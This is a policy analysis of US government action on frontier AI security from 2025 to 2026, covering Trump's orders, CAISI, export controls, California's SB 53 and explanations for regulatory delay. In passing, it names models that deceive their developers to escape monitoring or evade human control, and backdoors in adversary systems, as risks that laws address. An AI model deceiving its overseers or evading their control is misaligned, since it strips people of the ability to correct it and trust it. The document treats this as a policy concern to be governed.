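# US government engagement on frontier AI security: why competition and economic growth came first

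## How the US government can act on frontier AI, and the possible reasons for delay

When the AI developer Anthropic announced a new version of its safety policy in February 2026, it wrote that government action on AI safety had "moved slowly" and that the policy environment had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic sells frontier models and publicly argues for regulating them, so it is an interested party. Readers can check its claim against what federal bodies did between January 2025 and December 2026, but they need to know what those bodies had the power to do.

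Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies make. Frontier AI security means preventing severe harm from those models, whether through misuse, theft, or a model acting outside its authority. President Biden's 2023 order on AI (Federal Register, 2023) lists the abilities that worried officials. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically across many targets, or evade human control through deception. Theft matters because a model is a set of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies them has the model without the developer's monitoring. Discrimination by algorithms, deepfakes, lost jobs and data centers' electricity use are separate subjects, although politicians and voters often discuss them together with frontier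 AI security.

### The case for and against a government role

Companies have their own reasons to avoid disasters, so the need for government action is not obvious. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early statement of the case for it, concludes that self-regulation is unlikely to protect the public well enough. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives more detailed reasons. Market incentives will probably lead developers to spend too little on safety, and some of the harm from an accident falls on people other than the developer. The paper adds that a democratic government ought to have a say in a technology that may transform society.

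Anthropic's own reason is more practical. A single company, however willing, cannot reach the security standard SL5 alone. The research organization RAND defined SL5 as a standard that would protect model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND judged that reaching it was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community.

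*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that even if companies control AI risks badly, government officials would not necessarily control them better, because they often lack the technical expertise, information and speed. The paper also argues that market pressure makes companies reduce risks on their own, especially where users can see the improvement. This second argument is weaker for security, because users notice a chatbot's bad answers but cannot see how well its developer guards the model's weights. The point about expertise is harder to answer, and it helps explain why federal testing of models has depended on the companies' cooperation.

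### The instruments and who holds them

| Instrument | Who holds it | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Companies, until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; companies only where a statute already gives the president power over them |
| Testing by agreement | The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); security agencies for cyber abilities | Only companies that agree |
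| Export control | The Commerce Department | Companies, at once, with legal penalties |
| Procurement | The Defense Department and other agencies that buy AI | Companies that want federal business |
| Investigation | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and committees of Congress | Companies, which must produce documents or testimony |
| State law | State legislatures and attorneys general | Companies active in the state, unless federal law displaces it |

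*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) defines a rule as a binding requirement that a federal agency issues to carry out a law passed by Congress. Without a frontier AI statute, an agency has to apply an older law beyond its original purpose or ask companies to cooperate voluntarily. Agencies were still in this position on 2 December 2026, when Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation.

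A president can act faster by executive order, though a successor can revoke it. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is voluntary for companies. Developers may give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and section 3(c) bars reading the scheme as authority for mandatory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, decides which models have enough cyber ability to qualify. Under the same order, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues Binding Operational Directives, which bind civilian federal agencies but not AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers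 decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

Some AI companies had agreed to government testing before that order. CAISI, which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. Google and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed in May 2026 to give the government access for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

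Export controls let the government act much more immediately. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory preclearance, Anthropic announced that the government had sent it a letter telling it to suspend access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, and Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that act, Commerce can privately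 "inform" a company that it needs a license for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China, but never one this broad.

If that reading of the law is right, the executive branch already had binding power over frontier models and could use it very quickly, so a lack of legal power cannot by itself explain delay. But the government lacked a public standard for using that power. Similarly, according to Just Security's analysis, Commerce may have only one-off private directives to use unless the government considers broader safety rules.

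The government can also influence AI companies as a customer. The Defense Department used this position harshly in early 2026, when it labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 took a milder approach, requiring national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable, steerable and controllable. Investigations are another option, and they may expose failures, but they do not set safety standards. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand records and sue over deceptive practices, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas.

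States can legislate where Congress has not. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which Anthropic cites as successes, require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Congress can override, or preempt, such laws. A president cannot do this by executive order, but he can direct the Justice Department to sue states and can attach conditions to some federal funding.

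### The starting point before 2025

The Biden administration began with voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, made at the White House in July 2023. The companies agreed to test models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights. No new statute backed the commitments, and they set no penalty for a company that failed to meet them.

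Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, who possessed the model weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. Until Commerce set its own technical definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. The reporting section did not make developers wait for approval.

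The legal authority for the duty came from the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, describes as a Cold War-era law for ensuring the nation's defense. Because the duty rested on an order rather than its own statute, a new president could end it, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A 2026 Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, still use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

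A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. They led to no frontier AI statute, although there were proposals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a licensing agency at the first hearing, and in September 2023 the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework that included licensing.

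Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, grouped statements from the roughly 15 hours of testimony into themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. Senators took up all three ideas, the last of which Leach calls "AI nationalism". Some witnesses from outside the companies also believed in the benefits. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed a call to pause the largest training runs, put the value of general AI at no less than $14 quadrillion. Blumenthal said he did not think a pause would happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush.

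"American innovation" already framed the whole discussion under a Democratic president and a Democratic Senate. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses, so that Congress would not hinder innovation by regulating the technology itself. Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, contrasted America's market-driven approach with China's state-driven one. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia wanted national security worries balanced against "preserving the U.S. lead". Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values and asked how to promote AI that strengthened open markets and democracy. Anthropic's word "shifted" therefore needs some care, since competition was already a concern and could only gain or lose weight after January 2025.

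Leach's study gives illustrative quotations but no counts, so it shows that the three ideas were present and shared, but is weaker evidence that they dominated. Leach also writes as a critic of the industry. In the text, Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight labelled only "tech industry" and five more for whom it is a partial or former label. Not all of the testimony was cheerful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned Congress of "extraordinarily grave threats".

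### Six possible reasons for delay

Each explanation is useful only if it leads one to expect something that the others do not.

One possible reason for delay is rivalry with China, because officials may think rules would slow American companies and hand the lead to Chinese ones. If this explanation is right, measures that burden Chinese developers should advance while measures that burden American ones stall, under presidents of both parties. Part of that pattern is well established. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, date the controls on semiconductor exports to 2020, under Trump, and count four expansions under Biden. A decision to sell China better chips for revenue would be evidence against this explanation.

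Economic growth is a separate motive from competition with China, though politicians often name the two together. Officials with this motive worry about losing investment, jobs and tax revenue at home, and would worry even if China had no AI industry. In his June 2026 order, Trump takes credit for growth achieved by "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. An official who cared mainly about growth would accept cheap rules and resist expensive ones, and would be as willing to loosen chip export controls as domestic rules, since loosening either raises sales.

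Industry influence means that companies get the policy they want through lobbying, campaign money or the government's reliance on their expertise. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* treats reliance on expertise as a particular concern for AI, because the regulated firms are often best placed to produce the technical knowledge that regulators need. But research on business influence is divided, and early studies of federal rulemaking found little sign that taking part gave industry a disproportionate say. An official's agreement with a company is not enough to show influence, because the official may have held the view anyway. Better evidence would be that an official changed position after lobbying with no new facts to explain it, or that policy followed the companies with better access when companies disagreed.

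A more innocent explanation for the delay is that nobody has shown clearly enough how dangerous the models are. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If unclear evidence is holding the government back, it would be likely to act first where the danger is easiest to demonstrate. The June 2026 order fits that pattern, since its threshold concerns only cyber abilities.

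Another possible reason for delay is veto points, where one person or group can stop a measure. A bill has to get through committees and both chambers, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and the president can refuse to sign. If veto points explain the delay, bills with support in both parties should die without a vote, while measures that need a single signature go ahead. Disputes over jurisdiction would be another sign. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that, after the November 2026 elections, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Veto points explain delay in Congress well, but they don't explain why a president who could have tried to impose reporting duties chose a voluntary scheme.

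A final possible reason for delay is party identity. Politicians may treat support for regulation as a sign of party membership and judge a rule by who proposes it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, reports that parties are beginning to give AI very different political meanings, and mentions the moratorium on new data centers that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed. If party identity explains the delay, the expected signs would be votes along party lines and politicians who reverse their positions when the White House changes hands. A dispute in Utah fits this explanation poorly because both sides were Republican. Doug Fiefia, a state legislator, wrote a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House told the state senate's majority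 leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill failed.

### Two possible reasons for action

A focusing event might end a delay. Political scientists use the term for a sudden, relatively rare and harmful event that moves an issue up the political agenda. The idea comes from John Kingdon's account of policymaking, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes. Kingdon described three independent streams: problems that people recognize, solutions that specialists have worked out, and the state of politics. Policy tends to change when the three meet, and a disaster can bring them together by making a problem impossible to ignore.

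A focusing event does not guarantee a law. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of these events changed the dominant issues on the agenda, but that interest groups then worked to expand or contain the issue. Groups that don't oppose regulation also try to contain issues. When the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 over reported ways around their safeguards, Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and common to other models.

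AI incidents have influenced policy before, on a smaller scale. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) cites the pushback against discriminatory algorithms used to select UK visa applicants. If shocks drive action on frontier AI, federal measures should cluster in the weeks after an incident, address the type of harm it exposed, and draw on existing proposals. If only hearings and statements followed, that would mean the shock had put the issue on the agenda without leading to action.

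Pressure from voters works more slowly. Its signs would include candidates changing position before an election, members in competitive seats shifting their views, and priority going to whatever voters complain about most, which may not be frontier security. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports a November 2026 exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined AI with data centers, that figure may include voters who are angry about a local data center but have no opinion on the theft of model weights.

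### Reading the evidence

People's stated reasons are not always their real ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts Mark Zuckerberg's prepared talking points for his 2018 Senate testimony, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Rivalry with China was already an argument against interference years before frontier AI became a political issue. People who use it today may believe it, find it convenient, or both. Their conduct is therefore better evidence of their motives than their speeches, especially when a stated reason and an obvious interest would lead to different actions.

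Even the government's actions cannot establish why it delayed. Eight episodes between the repeal of Biden's order and the bills of December 2026 are too few to prove a cause, especially since they all fall under one president and earlier ones shaped later ones. Several explanations also predict the same action. Worry about China, deference to industry, and evidence that is clear only for cyber risks would each make a voluntary order on those risks likely. Episodes are more informative when the explanations predict different actions. For example, a government that put economic growth first would allow a sale of advanced chips to China, while one that put rivalry with China first would block it.

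## The 2025 reversal: from the Biden AI order to the AI Action Plan

### The revocation and Order 14179

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation was one line of Executive Order 14148, which rescinded Biden's orders on many subjects. That line was section 2(ggg), according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an unofficial copy of part of the US Code. Revoking the order ended Biden's instruction to the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most powerful models.

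The Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised this repeal, on the grounds that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. The promise came before Trump's officials could have learned anything in office about frontier models, so party identity is probably part of the explanation. But it can't be all of it, because Trump immediately repealed the order that placed duties on developers while keeping another Biden AI order that helped them build. That order, Order 14141, signed on 14 January 2025, covered building the infrastructure that American economic competitiveness in AI would need. It stayed in force for another six months, until Trump replaced it with his own order on data centers.

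Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which fills less than two pages. The order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It also calls for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the order, and "safe" appears only where it cites the title of Biden's order.

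Under section 5, three officials had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order: the president's science adviser, his national security adviser, and his special adviser for AI and crypto, the technology investor David Sacks. If they found an action that was, or might be, inconsistent with the dominance policy, the agency responsible had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so, where the law allowed. Agencies that could not finish at once had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Under section 4, the same three officials had 180 days to produce an action plan.

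Order 14179 did not automatically cancel the work done under Biden's order. The "may be inconsistent" standard made that work easy to cancel, but the review also let officials keep what they found useful. Some federal work was never at risk. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that NIST had published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework before Biden's order and that the framework remained in effect. Sector regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration kept issuing their own AI guidance. The US AI Safety Institute also survived, although *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes its fate as uncertain at first.

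### Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to foreign governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He told them the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety", but by building. His speech changed no law, but he signaled to agencies and allies that they should avoid the word "safety". Siddiqui and colleagues consider this change of framing the most notable shift in the administration's early months.

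They also write that the new administration kept Biden's controls on chip exports, continued to take part in setting global standards, and remained willing to hold some talks with the Chinese government. This is their reading of the first weeks of 2025, separate from their main analysis of 44 American and Chinese documents, which they collected in April 2024, before the reversal.

### From Safety Institute to CAISI

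On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title. Lutnick did not need Congress's approval because Congress had never established the institute by statute. A year later a draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a center at NIST by law, under a third name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

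CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept much of its old job. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to make voluntary agreements with AI developers, lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security, and help write guidelines and voluntary standards for securing AI systems. The department also told it to work on evaluation methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

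Other duties turned the center towards competition. CAISI was to assess the abilities of American and "adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition in AI. It was also to look for backdoors and other covert behavior in adversaries' products, and to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The statement calls CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. A testing center needs companies' cooperation, but CAISI now had to defend the companies whose models it evaluated against foreign regulators.

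The list of dangers also changed. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's order had also named radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that evade human control through deception. The words "such as" could cover those, and the statement elsewhere refers to threats within systems developed in the United States. But it mentions covert behavior only in adversaries' systems, and it never mentions that an American model might act outside its authority. The word "demonstrable" is consistent with the explanation that officials act on the dangers that are easiest to show.

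Lutnick's justification is harder to follow. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, but the Safety Institute's tests were voluntary and it had no power to limit anyone. The day after the announcement, Carvao (2025), a Harvard fellow and former IBM executive, noticed that Lutnick contradicted himself by freeing companies from national security standards while promising that CAISI would hold their products to them. At the time, Carvao thought the administration had confirmed its commitment to standards and changed the emphasis to "secure innovation".

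A month later Carvao (2025) was more critical, and described the renaming as a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had taken nearly the opposite view. Its statement, published by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Later events favor MacKenzie on whether testing continued, since companies were still agreeing to government testing in May 2026. Carvao's point was about priorities. Staff numbers and budgets would be a better test of those, but the Commerce statement gave no figures for either.

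### What the Action Plan asked for

The White House released America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, almost exactly 180 days after Order 14179. Its three pillars are faster innovation, American AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, the plan sets out actions for federal agencies but places no binding obligations on companies that develop or deploy AI. The plan therefore did not replace the reporting duty that Trump had ended in January.

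The AI Action Plan contains a fair amount about security. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) divides the plan into 30 sections, with 16 on industrial policy, seven on safety and security, five on national security and two on civil and human rights. Two of the industrial policy sections also bear on frontier AI security, because they concern the evaluation of AI systems and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. With those two, nine of the 30 sections bear on frontier AI security, not counting the sections on export controls.

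The plan called for CAISI to work with developers to test frontier systems for national security risks. It warned that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction. It proposed a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI threats. The plan also asked agencies to add AI to their cyber incident response plans and called for high-security data centers for military and intelligence use.

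The plan's biosecurity section went furthest. Anyone trying to make a dangerous virus would probably have to order synthetic genetic material, so the plan recommended that all institutions with federal research funding buy only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It called for enforcing this rule rather than relying on voluntary attestation. Officials were evidently willing to recommend a compulsory safeguard against an AI-related danger, but the burden would fall on laboratories and DNA suppliers, and frontier developers would have no new duty.

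The same officials who wanted fewer rules for AI companies took misuse seriously enough to ask for testing and screening, so the record does not support calling this neglect. But they left out any way to make a developer submit to a test, report its results or delay a release.

### Measuring the change in official language

Several researchers have tried to measure the new vocabulary. Carvão and colleagues used advice from 24 expert interviews to compile 91 policy documents, most of them American. They wrote 31 criteria under five headings: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. Under the last heading, testing requirements carry 25% of the weight and whistleblower protection 10%. A program cuts each document into overlapping 200-word passages, converts the passages and criteria into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning),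 and measures how close each passage is to each criterion. The document's score on a criterion is that of its best-matching passage. The weighted scores can range from 0 to 100, but most fall between about 35 and 60.

All seven Action Plan sections that the researchers filed under safety score higher on national security.

| Action Plan section | National security | Safety and security | Industrial policy |
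| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure-by-design AI | 61.5 | 55.8 | 53.6 |
| Cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | 58.6 | 47.8 | 48.2 |
| Protecting AI innovations | 58.0 | 46.8 | 51.5 |
| High-security data centers | 54.7 | 44.4 | 49.3 |
| Biosecurity | 54.4 | 47.1 | 47.9 |
| Evaluating frontier systems | 53.6 | 46.2 | 43.2 |
| Responding to AI incidents | 52.3 | 47.3 | 45.5 |

The seven sections average 56.1 on national security and 47.9 on safety. The published scores for the other 13 documents in the safety group, which include California's SB 53, the EU AI Act and NIST's framework, average 53.8 on national security and 55.2 on safety. The detailed criteria explain the difference. Six of the seven sections are closest to the cybersecurity criterion, and six are furthest from the one on third-party audits. The plan's safety language is mostly about protecting systems from attackers and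 has little to do with outside supervision of developers.

The scores show which topics a text discusses, but the researchers warn that the program does not distinguish between promoting something and restricting it. Scoring each document by its best-matching passage also favors long documents, which have more chances of a close match. This puts the short Action Plan sections at a disadvantage, so length alone would not explain why they score higher than the other documents on national security. The appendix also seems to contain copying errors, since three different documents on export controls have identical scores on all six national security criteria.

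A more serious problem is that the 91 documents include neither Order 14110 nor Order 14179. The closest available comparison is between Biden's infrastructure order and the data center order Trump replaced it with. The safety score falls from 49.8 to 41.4, but the other four scores also fall, by 5.5 to 7.6 points. Biden's order was much longer, which may account for most of the difference.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, studied the language of executives and investors instead of officials. The study covers 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two by each of seven people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. Pérez-Urbina labeled sentences that express excessive trust in technology as a solution to social problems, and sentences that contradict this view or propose other solutions. The score for a text's overall leaning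 is the first count minus the second, after both are weighted and adjusted for length.

Ten of the 14 texts promise a near-utopian future and claim that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. The seven authors disagree widely, though. Both texts by the investor Marc Andreessen are strongly and one-sidedly enthusiastic, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy are the most critical in the corpus. Pérez-Urbina finds that views polarized after ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and that enthusiasm generally increased. Pichai's titles give some idea of the change, from "Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI" in 2020 to "The AI Action Summit: A golden age of innovation" in 2025.

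The evidence for a trend is thin, because the study uses two texts per person and the author chose the weights. If the trend is real, the executives' language had begun to change while Biden was president. That timing is consistent with industry influencing the government's vocabulary, but equally consistent with an investment boom that affected both. The study contains no official documents, so it provides no way to distinguish between these explanations.

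### The administration's reasons and its critics

Officials usually gave economic and security reasons together. George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025) reproduces an order that Trump signed on the day of the Action Plan to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. Its first section predicts that AI will shape the economy, national security and "global competitiveness" for decades. Sacks signed the Action Plan's introduction with the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They described a race for global dominance whose winner would set the world's AI standards and gain economic and military benefits. Such statements cannot show whether growth or rivalry mattered more, because both were reasons for the same policy.

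A reasonable argument for the reversal is that detailed rules for a new technology can lock early assumptions into law, as Carvão and colleagues acknowledge, though they do not advocate deregulation. Biden's reporting threshold, a fixed amount of computation, was open to this objection. In early 2025 Chinese developers released systems that, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), rivaled the most advanced American ones on some benchmarks and in the resources needed to train them. If capable models could be trained with less computation, the threshold would miss more of them. This was a reason to improve the threshold, but the Trump administration did not propose a better one.

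In Paris, Vance suggested that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Economists have worried about this since George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the firms it regulates, and the question is fair for any developer that lobbies for rules, including Anthropic. Still, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* reports that various large technology companies welcomed deregulation. Vance's question applies equally to companies that wanted the Biden order revoked, since they can have selfish reasons too.

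The critics' best reply is that if governments wait for "demonstrable" risks, they will act when change is already difficult. Carvão and colleagues describe this problem as the Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar who set it out in 1980. Governments can shape a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it is hard to change. Reporting duties partly address this because they give officials information without making developers wait for approval. Trump's first step therefore removed one of the less burdensome ways to find out whether stricter rules were needed. The administration could answer that voluntary testing supplies the same information, but it does so only for companies that agree to it.

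### The same turn in Britain and the EU

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after Vance's speech and more than three months before Lutnick renamed the American one. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that the institute's fundamental objectives did not change, and suggests the government may have wanted to match its American ally's messaging. Britain and the United States also both declined to sign the Paris summit's closing declaration.

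Britain hosted the first of these summits in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. France named its own the "AI Action Summit" before Trump returned to office, so his administration cannot have caused that change of emphasis.

The European Union moved in the opposite direction and then partly turned back. It passed the AI Act in 2024, and in early 2025, while Trump's officials were reviewing Biden's order, European regulators were still preparing a code of practice for general-purpose models. The EU later postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. On Carvão and colleagues' scale, the AI Act scores 58.1 on safety and 44.4 on industrial policy, while the AI Continent Action Plan, a 2025 strategy for building up European AI, scores 45.8 and 52.9. Some of that difference comes from comparing a law with an investment strategy. The EU also adopted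 the strategy without repealing the Act.

The US, Britain and the EU were all concerned about investment and competitiveness. That concern can explain why Britain's Labour government and officials in Brussels gave more weight to growth, which American party politics cannot directly explain. American pressure may also have influenced them, and the date of the British renaming is consistent with that. Party identity better explains what Trump did on his first day, when he ended an existing duty on frontier developers, as his party had promised before the election. By contrast, Britain changed a name and the EU delayed duties that lay mostly outside frontier AI security.

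## State AI laws, the federal attempts to override them, and the argument from economic growth

When Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, frontier developers lost their only federal reporting duty, and no state had yet imposed one. California had come close in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Three states have since enacted frontier AI laws that require less than SB 1047 would have, while the White House and its allies in Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws in general.

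### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have made developers of large models send safety plans to California's attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would also have had to be able to turn those models off. The State Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that Elon Musk supported it and that Nancy Pelosi, the San Francisco congresswoman, criticized it as a possible threat to innovation. OpenAI also opposed it, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024).

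In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that the danger was real and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He objected that the bill, by covering only the largest and most expensive models, could miss a small but dangerous one, and that it applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence and pointed to guidance the US AI Safety Institute was then developing.

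Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which also uses size thresholds to determine what it covers. His objection to such thresholds therefore can't fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The bills differ much more in what they require. Unlike the vetoed bill, SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for the harm their models cause, require an off switch, or create a state board to oversee frontier models. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the California Governor's Office, credits a report by experts Newsom had convened and cites "the failure of the federal government to enact comprehensive, sensible AI policy" as one reason for the state to act.

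### What SB 53 requires

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases a new one and tell the state about serious incidents. Most other duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

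A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

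The framework has to cover capability thresholds, outside testing, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risks from models that the developer uses internally. But the developer chooses the thresholds and protections, so it could write a weak framework and comply with it. It would have to do so publicly, though, and the law forbids false or misleading statements about its compliance.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers also send the office regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Some of this resembles the information that Commerce would have collected under Biden's order, but it goes to the state, which may pass incident reports on to the federal government.

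SB 53's definition of an incident leaves a serious gap because it includes theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's weights, the developer would have no duty under the law to report it if nobody had yet been hurt. The law is stricter about deception. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and this materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt.

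Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law also bars developers from retaliating against employees in safety roles who report a serious danger or a violation, and those employees can sue on their own behalf.

The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored California's SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The Senate passed it 29 to 8 in the final vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

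### New York and Illinois

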